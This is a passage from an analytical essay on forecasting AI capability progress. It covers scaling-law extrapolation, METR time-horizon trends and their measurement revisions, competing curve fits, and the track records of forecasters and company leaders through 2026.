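Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump often comes from how the task is scored. If a ten-token answer counts only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right half the time will produce the full answer about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per token it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95%, 60%. Steady improvement on each token therefore looks like a sudden jump in the task score. Marin's Delphi models show the same pattern, with benchmark scores that stay near chance below about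 $10^{21}$ operations while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly.

This doesn't explain every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues found tasks on which performance starts to improve only once the loss falls below a threshold. A smoother measure also helps forecasters only if they know how to convert it into the score that matters. For example, a program with 95% of its tokens right is of little use to a customer who needs it to work.

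OpenAI had partial success in predicting GPT-4's ability to write short programs. It excluded the 15 hardest problems in a standard test and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Before GPT-4's training finished, it registered predictions based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The predictions were close for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. On another task, which asks whether a bet was sensible given its odds, regardless of the outcome, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

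Averages over many tasks are easier to predict than single tasks. David Owen of Epoch AI tested this in 2024 by extrapolating benchmark scores across a tenfold increase in compute. The average error was about 6 percentage points for a combined score and 18 for individual tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped, or followed no clear trend. Details of the experiment also mattered. They compared two research groups' results on ten tasks that both had used, and three tasks showed different trends, in one case because one group's models covered too narrow a range for the trend to show.

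Some researchers have since done better. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski et al., 2026) predicted accuracy for training budgets up to 6.7 times larger than those in its fit. That is useful to a developer, but much shorter than the 300-fold extrapolation of Delphi's loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to make the forecasts, on the premise that no simple family of curves fits all tasks.

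Could a formula allow for a bend in advance? In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Caballero and colleagues joined several power laws smoothly together. With one bend, at scale $d$, their formula is

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\left[1 + \left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right]^{-c_1 f}$$

where $c_1$ is the change of slope and $f$ sets how gradual the bend is. They report that it extrapolates accurately and usually needs few bends. It also fits almost anything, since with enough segments it can match any smooth curve. The trouble is in the bracket. If $c_1$ is 0.3 and $f$ is 0.5, the bracket changes the result by only 0.15% when $x$ is a tenth of $d$, but divides it by four when $x$ is a hundred times $d$. Nobody could measure $c_1$ from the early data. The formula can describe a bend that has begun, and perhaps predict how it will continue, but it can't give notice of one that the data don't yet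 show.

### Reinforcement learning and time to answer

Developers now spend much of their compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Extrapolations for this kind of training are mostly much shorter. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to a model's success rate over the first 50,000 hours of processor time. The curve still matched the model's success rate at 100,000 hours, but that is only twice the processor time used for the fit.

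*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares a curve that levels off with one that rises without limit, adding the same amount to the score with every doubling of compute. Both fit the early data almost perfectly. Their forecasts were reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also uses the rising curve, but only as a local approximation, and warns against reading it as evidence of unlimited improvement. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate predictions over a wider range in two computer games, up to a hundredfold increase in compute. Ratings of the kind used for chess players were much more predictable in these games than average scores.

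Models can also use more compute when they answer, such as by making many attempts at a problem. Bradley Brown and colleagues found in 2024 that the share of problems solved at least once kept rising as the number of attempts grew over four orders of magnitude. How far such a trend continues depends on how often models solve the hardest problems. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success on half the problems in a set and a 0.1% chance on the other half. The model will solve about 5% of the set with one attempt per problem, 33% with ten and 82% with a thousand. If its chance on the harder half is 0.001% instead, the first two figures hardly change, but a thousand attempts solve only about 50%.

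### What the tests hold fixed

In all these tests, researchers changed the scale and either kept the training method the same or adjusted it by a rule set beforehand, because otherwise the small runs would be of little use for predicting the large one. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that forecasts become less certain with distance even when the formula is right, and that a change in the data or the way a model learns can change the curve itself. The link from loss to ability can also change with the data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on evidence that models with equal loss have equal abilities, but this holds only while the training data stay the same.

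Chinchilla shows how much a change of method can reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss. By Hoffmann's formula, a model with Gopher's ratio of parameters to training tokens would have needed about three times Chinchilla's compute to reach the same loss. More runs at Gopher's ratio would have given a more precise curve of loss against compute for that ratio, but would not have shown that a different ratio could reach lower loss with the same compute.

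*Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reviews a forecast made outside OpenAI that used published scaling laws to predict that GPT-4 would score 79.4% on MMLU. The actual score was 86.4%, and the previous record was 75.2%. The forecaster had assumed that GPT-4 contained no significant algorithmic advance, whereas OpenAI knew its own methods. That assumption may not fully explain the error, because the forecaster also had to estimate GPT-4's compute and convert its loss into a score.

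Automated AI research would change how quickly methods improve. In the simplest case, better methods act like extra compute, and we can write

$$L = E + k\,(mC)^{-0.155}$$

where $C$ is compute and $m$ is how many times more efficient the methods are than those in the fit. A scaling law is fitted with $m$ equal to 1. If human researchers triple efficiency every year, $m$ is 27 after three years, and the distance to the floor falls by 40% with no extra compute. If automated research raises efficiency tenfold every year, $m$ is 1,000 and the distance falls by 66%. The law converts either assumption into a loss, but the small runs contain no information about which is right. A constant-trend model and a feedback model can therefore use the same scaling law, and its success, even across a factor of 10,000 in compute, doesn't favour one over the other.

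The real case is harder, because a new method might also change the exponent or make text prediction a poor guide to ability, as reinforcement learning has partly done already. Even in the simple case, forecasters have to estimate the growth of $m$ from other evidence, such as how fast AI has improved from year to year or how much progress extra research effort produces.

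## How well have extrapolated trends in AI capability held up?

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues reported that the 50% time horizon of the leading AI models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. The fit did not include later models, so each one METR has since measured is an out-of-sample test of the trend.

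### The time horizon since March 2025

The exact doubling time in that report was 212 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025, so the trend implies that the best model $t$ days later should have a horizon of

$$50 \text{ minutes} \times 2^{\,t/212}$$

The next table compares this with METR's measurements, in hours, with 95% intervals in brackets. METR measured the first three models twice, once on its original tasks and once on the larger set it introduced in January 2026.

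| Model | Date | Implied by the trend | Measured, original tasks | Measured, later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.0 | 1.6 (0.8–2.8) | 2.0 (1.2–3.4) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.4 | 2.3 (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.0 | 4.8 (1.8–21) | 5.3 (2.8–12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2.6 | – | 12 (5.3–66) |
| GPT-6 Astra | by November 2026 | 6.6 | – | about 40 |

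The first three rows use figures from METR (2026), and the fourth uses one from Planned Obsolescence. The last figure is rougher. Kinniment and colleagues published METR's newest measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in those measurements, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models finished tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours.

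On the original tasks, all three intervals contain the trend's value, and METR described growth during 2025 as consistent with the historical rate. But every measurement was above the trend, and on the later tasks none of the intervals contains it. By February 2026, even the lower bound for Claude Opus 4.6 was about twice the trend's value. By November 2026, the trend was too low by a factor of about six, and it would not have reached a 40-hour horizon until May 2028. Including models up to November 2025, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days on the original tasks, with an interval of 162 to 223. Even a doubling time of 162 days would have raised the trend's value for November 2026 to only 13 hours.

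A forecaster could have done better by restarting the trend from each new model, much as the economic forecasters Lucas described kept adjusting the constant in their equations. In January 2026, the forecaster would have started from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of 5.3 hours. There were three growth rates to choose from in METR's revised data, depending on how far back the trend was fitted.

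| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Implied horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 36 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 90 hours |

The middle one came closest, but nobody could have known that in January. A long window includes years when progress was slower, and a short one contains few models. METR's original report had already mentioned that progress might have sped up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January revision, points out that only six models supported that estimate. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that rate implies a horizon of between 15 and 102 hours by November 2026. The range includes the measured value but is too wide to be much use.

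The same post estimated that capability was growing tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on compute. Growing tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months, the same doubling time that Faisal reports from METR's November update. So there is no sign yet of the predicted slowdown, or of a further speed-up. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also describes the growth as still exponential. On a logarithmic scale, the record since 2019 looks like a straight line that becomes steeper in about 2024, with no obvious upward curve since. However, a doubling time fitted to several years of models would be slow to show a change in the last few months.

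### A broader measure of progress

METR's tasks mostly involve software, so its trend might not hold for other abilities. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index but with different units. They found that leading models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

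In their backtest, a forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too slow. The scores of individual models suggest why. GPT-4 scored 1.60 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 in June 2024, a gain of 0.21 in fifteen months. GPT-5 scored 2.65 in August 2025, a gain of 0.84 in less than fourteen months. (This exaggerates the contrast, because GPT-4 was unusually good for its time. Claude 2.0, which came out four months later, scored only 1.40.)

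Ho and colleagues also found a way to convert their scores into time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that METR had measured and checked it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation. If $C$ is a model's score, the line is

$$\text{time horizon in minutes} = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

Adding 0.55 a year to GPT-5's score gives a forecast of 3.36 by November 2026, which converts to a horizon of about 41 hours. Uncertainty in the growth rate alone puts the range at 26 to 73 hours. The forecast is very close to the working week that METR's update found, and much closer than the forecast from the original seven-month doubling trend. Growth of 0.55 a year converts to a doubling of the horizon about every four months, so this forecast already included most of the faster growth.

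Some of that accuracy was probably luck. The formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of 3.0 hours, but METR had measured 2.3 on the original tasks, and the November measurements used different tasks. The method also reduces each model to a single number, although companies specialise. For example, Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores implied, and some did worse on a benchmark that uses images.

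### Why did progress speed up?

The speed-up was visible well before 2026. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) estimated that the horizon had doubled around every 210 days historically, every 185 in 2024 and every 135 in 2025. Epoch AI found that its capabilities index had risen almost twice as fast since the spring of 2024 as before.

AI is unlikely to have caused much of this speedup. GPT-4o, a leading model released in May 2024, had a horizon of less than ten minutes on METR's tasks, so AI could hardly have been doing a large part of AI research that spring. Even the AI 2027 forecasters put the multiplier for early 2025 at only about 1.1, which would shorten a 210-day doubling time to 191 days. Shortening it to 135 days would have required a multiplier of nearly 1.6.

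A change in training methods better explains the early part of the speed-up. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and other companies followed. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson attributes some of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, which made progress easier without any increase in research effort. He thinks AI's own labour has mattered more lately. But EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic starts in October 2025. That is about a year and a half after the bend in Epoch AI's index.

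So the first trend failed, but mostly not for the reason proposed in a feedback model. Both the feedback model and the constant-trend model need an extra assumption about new training methods to explain 2024 and 2025. With that assumption, the early speed-up is only weak evidence for one model over the other. Later accelerations also become harder to interpret, because if new methods can raise the growth rate by half or more, a faster trend in 2027 would not by itself show that the results of AI research were speeding up further research.

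### A plateau fitted to the same data

Ge and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, up to November 2025. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025. Its typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes for METR's exponential (mean squared errors of 27 and 340).

This comparison used the same data as the fit, and it was uneven. An S-curve has three adjustable numbers, while an exponential has two. Ge and colleagues also chose their curve to minimise squared errors in minutes, whereas METR had fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon. An error of 30 minutes on a three-hour horizon adds 900 to the squared error. Predicting ten minutes for a five-minute horizon adds only 25, although that error is larger on a logarithmic scale. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the two curves were not directly comparable.

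Ge and colleagues' S-curve is steepest in June 2025, and an S-curve of this kind is steepest halfway to its ceiling. The horizon that month was between o3's 94 minutes and GPT-5's 138, which implies a ceiling of about three to five hours. Their paper was released on 9 February 2026. Later that month METR published its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval, after a correction in March, starts at 5.3 hours. By November the best models were at around 40 hours, so the S-curve failed sooner and by more than the exponential it was meant to challenge.

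Their second model, which is harder to dismiss, multiplies two S-curves, one for a model's basic abilities and another for its reasoning. The first curve was steepest in November 2024, and the second was predicted to be steepest in June 2026. They also proved that a product of many such curves can grow roughly exponentially for as long as new ones keep arriving, then level off after the last. On this view, METR's extrapolation implicitly assumes that researchers will keep finding new methods at about the right time. The doubling time reported in November 2026 shows no slowdown, but it was reported less than six months after the predicted turning point. If growth continues, a supporter of the model can always add a third S-curve for whatever method sustained it.

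METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a more general reason to distrust such fits. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Curves that bend upwards have the same problem, as titotal showed with METR's data in 2025. METR had also tried a hyperbola in its original report and found that an exponential fitted much better. That was evidence against only one accelerating curve, and it came from a period when AI was doing very little research.

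### Did the measuring instrument change?

The tests so far depend on a one-hour horizon meaning the same thing throughout. In January 2026, however, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, altered 53 and switched to different software for running the tasks. On the new set, the estimated horizons of two older GPT-4 models fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. These revised estimates make the trend steeper, even though the models haven't changed.

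Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the two versions using seven models that METR had measured on both. His fit was

$$\log_2(\text{new horizon}) = a + 1.206 \times \log_2(\text{old horizon})$$

A slope of 1 would mean the revision multiplied every horizon by the same amount, leaving the doubling time unchanged. With a slope of 1.206, a tenfold gain on the old version becomes a 16-fold gain on the new one, and a seven-month doubling time becomes 5.8 months. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.021 to 1.390. Costa calculates that a comparison this small would reliably detect only slopes that differ from 1 by about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% difference might take 31 models.

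The revision explains part of the apparent speed-up, but probably not most of it, because METR's doubling time for models since 2024 was 109 days even on the original tasks. The November update changed the tasks again, so its doubling time of 3.6 months is hard to compare precisely with those from either earlier version.

Costa's audit also shows why the causes of the changes in the trend are hard to identify. A correction like the one Hausfather and colleagues applied to climate projections would need capability and compute figures for the same systems. Only seven of the 62 systems in Costa's sample have both a METR horizon and an estimate of training compute. All 26 systems that METR had measured are closed, meaning that companies keep their parameters private, and companies rarely disclose the training compute of closed systems. The sample has no compute estimate for any closed model from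 2026, so the correction is impossible for the models whose progress is in dispute.

Most of the evidence also comes from one source, METR, which supplied 52 of the 71 main quantitative results in the audit (73%). If METR's tasks have some unusual property, all 52 results will share it, so they are much weaker evidence than 52 independent measurements would be. Ho and colleagues' scores are therefore a useful check, although they used METR's data to fit the conversion from scores to hours.

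### What the horizon measures

METR's estimates are least certain for the strongest models, because it has few tasks that those models fail. By May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task set at the time. Of the 31 tasks in that set expected to take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. That is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide.

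Small numbers of tasks caused problems earlier too. *How to game the METR plot* objects that people were drawing large conclusions from just 14 tasks. In its example, METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes, even though the model succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. The estimate was this low because METR fits a smooth curve through success rates at all lengths, and the model failed every task of two to four hours, which pulled the curve down.

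Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people affect the level of the time horizon more than its growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data to allow for uncertainty in those estimates. A systematic error as large as the usual variation between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

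Another question is whether each doubling represents the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied it with METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They modelled the probability $p$ that a system completes a task as

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\,f(\log_2 t)$$

where $\alpha$ is the system's ability, $\beta$ is a constant, $t$ is the time the task takes a person, and $f$ converts that time into difficulty for an AI. METR's method treats $f$ as a straight line, so every doubling of $t$ adds the same difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian let it bend. They found that $f$ is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is thus only slightly harder for an AI than one that takes three. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is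 much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains on METR's chart.

To check whether the bend was just an accident of the fit, they repeatedly left out about a fifth of the task families and predicted their results. Their models did better than METR's approach on all twelve measures of accuracy. This was an out-of-sample test across tasks, but not across time.

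Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted each system's rescaled ability $\alpha$ instead of its horizon, the result almost exactly matched METR's chart. METR's straight line seems to work as a measure of general ability even where its figures in minutes are misleading. So the flat stretch, which leading models crossed between about 2023 and early 2025, is unlikely to have created the speed-up.

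The flat stretch matters more for extrapolation. Nguyen and Fithian point out that there is no particular reason to expect difficulty to keep rising in a straight line for tasks longer than those METR has tested. If a ten-week task were only slightly harder for an AI than a one-week task, a small gain in ability could make the horizon jump from one week to ten. If difficulty rose steeply instead, the horizon could stall while ability grew at its usual rate. A break in the time-horizon trend could therefore come entirely from how difficulty changes with task length.

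### Horizons on real work

Ramez Naam thinks the trend misleads people because companies' real work is much messier than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. He uses an 80% success rate and converts Epoch Capabilities Index scores into METR-style horizons. For the same models, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The horizons in the original AI 2027 scenario are more than 110 times as long as either company's figure.

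He also estimates that the best model on 1 September 2026 should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

METR's account of its method gives some reasons to expect a large gap. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can score. The people it times are skilled but new to the task, so they may need two hours for something that an employee who knows the code could do much faster. A model can therefore have a long horizon on METR's tasks but a short one when measured by employees' times. METR has also found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test does. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work and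 all of them fell below the standard it expects of employees, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index.

Naam records three replies to his argument, one of which is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong measure for the comparison. This objection has some merit, because he compares the companies' figures with horizons inferred from other benchmarks, at lengths where METR's own measurements are unreliable. But only an enormous conversion error could account for a factor of 33.

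The second reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam couldn't check this in the same way, since Anthropic has not published comparable data. Epoch AI's test is weak evidence against it, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was one of the models that fell short.

The last reply concerns impossible tasks, which could matter a great deal at an 80% success rate. If 15% of the tasks employees give to AI were impossible, perhaps because a necessary file is missing, a model would have to complete 94% of the others to succeed on 80% overall. If 20% were impossible, it would have to complete all the others. Impossible tasks matter less at a 50% success rate. With 15% impossible, the model would have to complete only 59% of the rest. METR removes tasks that turn out to be faulty, but nobody filters employees' real requests this way.

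Even if the gap is real, its size matters less for forecasting than whether it is growing. If the gap stays at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, progress on real work would trail progress on METR's tasks by a year and a half at the current pace, but the doubling time would be the same. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If that continues, a benchmark trend could keep predicting new benchmark results accurately while becoming a worse guide to how much AI research the models can do. Four months of data from one company is a short series, though, and METR's own trend looked quite different depending on whether the fit began in 2019 or 2024.

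## What do forecasters' track records show?

Progress in 2025 and 2026 was faster than METR's seven-month doubling time implied. Forecasters aren't limited to one curve and can also consider news and theory, so they might have predicted the faster progress. They mostly didn't, though they expected too much on some questions about the economy.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. Some were experts in one of those subjects, and the others were superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on questions about the near future.

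Thirty-eight of the questions had answers by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
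| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

By contrast, participants overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

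The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, though the rules had an advantage because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's answers was much better than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat extending the trend either. So the tournament gives little reason to think that human judgement improves on extrapolation over two or three years, let alone that it can detect a coming break.

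### A Millennium problem, decades early

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that in December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem of that kind, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, on 8 September 2026. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) also gives this date.

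A median of 2054 leaves half the probability for earlier years, and some of that may have fallen on 2026, so it is weaker evidence of a bad forecast than it seems. Forecasts with nearer deadlines are easier to judge. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave about a 5% chance of a solution that year. They did so only months before the event, with access to almost everything the public knew.

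The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 to survey the same people repeatedly. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median of 60% for 2040, but the estimates varied widely. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts gave at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less.

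Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the result. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but when thousands of people make predictions, someone will have predicted almost any outcome, so we would need to see the rest of his forecasts before inferring much about his skill.

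### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

One group did well on benchmarks. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, recruited mainly through the newsletter and social media of a project called AI Digest, forecast where AI would be at the end of the year. They were mostly early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The results come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

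| Measure | Value when they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55–72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2–24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
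| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

(Where the second column gives a range, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score while the survey was open.)

The benchmark forecasts were impressive, and only the one for Cybench was far off. The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, but even with the correct figure, forecasters who assumed revenue would triple each year would have predicted only about $19 billion.

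LEAP's panellists have been slower to catch up with AI progress. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the median expert in 2025 expected AI to score 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030. By September 2026 the best score was 94%, by Todd's figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the panel also forecast a score of 33% on a coding benchmark for 2030, and that a model reached it soon after the survey closed.

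The same thing happened in the spring of 2026, this time before the survey had closed. Panellists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The best figure when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that more than seven months of the year remained.

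Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421 respondents in the 2025 survey, but she still had trouble predicting time horizons in 2026. In January, when the best model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, she predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than 40. The next month, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In March, on Planned Obsolescence, she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours, though she doubted that METR would be able to measure it. By November the best models had reached roughly 40 hours, near the top of her original range. Unless December brings a very large jump, her January forecast will have been too low and her March forecast much too high.

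Todd, a writer on AI who also sits on the LEAP panel, compared several groups' forecasts of AI progress over the eighteen months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Todd's own forecasts were higher than most, but in the two cases where the result fell outside the stated range, the forecast was much too low. In one of these, Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, and AI passed it a year early.

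He explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. If he gave each trend a 50% chance, the midpoint was a reasonable estimate, even though the faster trend continued.

### Company leaders and AI 2027

The heads of AI companies were the only group in Todd's comparison that mostly expected too much, and he thinks they were just a little too optimistic. Someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

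A tally of famous predictions looks much worse for them. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 prominent predictions, of which five had been settled by September. Only the one about a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal came true. The other four were all too fast:

- that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021
- that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
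- that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

Five is a tiny sample, and the site covers the "loudest" predictions, which are probably more extreme than most. It also marks each prediction as a hit or a miss, so one that comes true a year late counts the same as one that never does.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) used a different method to grade their own scenario, AI 2027, comparing the pace of real progress with the pace they had predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a prediction that took twice as long as expected to come true would have a pace of 50%. They estimated that by early 2026 reality was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of predicted progress had taken about 18 months. They raised the figure to around 75% with later data, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised it to between 70% and 90%.

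The single figure combines errors in both directions. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was slightly higher than forecast, and by September 2026 Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year, while the scenario had predicted $38 billion for the largest AI company. For the 80% time horizon, the grade depends on which prediction is used. Progress was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the forecasters' model, but only 66% of the pace in their published curve, which contained a mistake.

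The scenario's most relevant quantity for forecasting a break is how much AI speeds up AI research, and that was behind schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of the early-2025 speed-up, so their figure for the end of that year was about what they had originally assumed for the start. The scenario forecast capabilities and revenue well, but the mechanism that was supposed to produce the break developed more slowly than predicted.

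### Jobs and growth

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on employment or GDP by now, and Todd counts these forecasts as about right. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that in July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market.

That CEO, Dario Amodei, warned in 2025 that half of entry-level white-collar jobs might disappear within five years and that unemployment could reach 20%. Sam Altman of OpenAI had also predicted large losses, but in May 2026 he admitted that his intuition had been wrong, according to Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026) (roughly, "Altman admits a mistake, Amodei changes his line"). Altman's concession is stronger evidence than the verdict on Amodei, whose five years run until 2030. The same article cites a Goldman Sachs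 estimate that AI was removing a net 16,000 US jobs a month. That comes to about 0.1% of all US jobs in a year, a real loss but far smaller than Amodei's numbers.

Predictions of extremely fast economic growth aren't due yet either. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) quote Amodei's suggestion of 10–15% a year and a forecast of 30% or more by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Moll and Imas, who are economists, accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4–5% more reasonable. If they are right, a forecaster could be correct about a break in AI progress and still be badly wrong about its effect on economic growth.

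### Many questions, few tests

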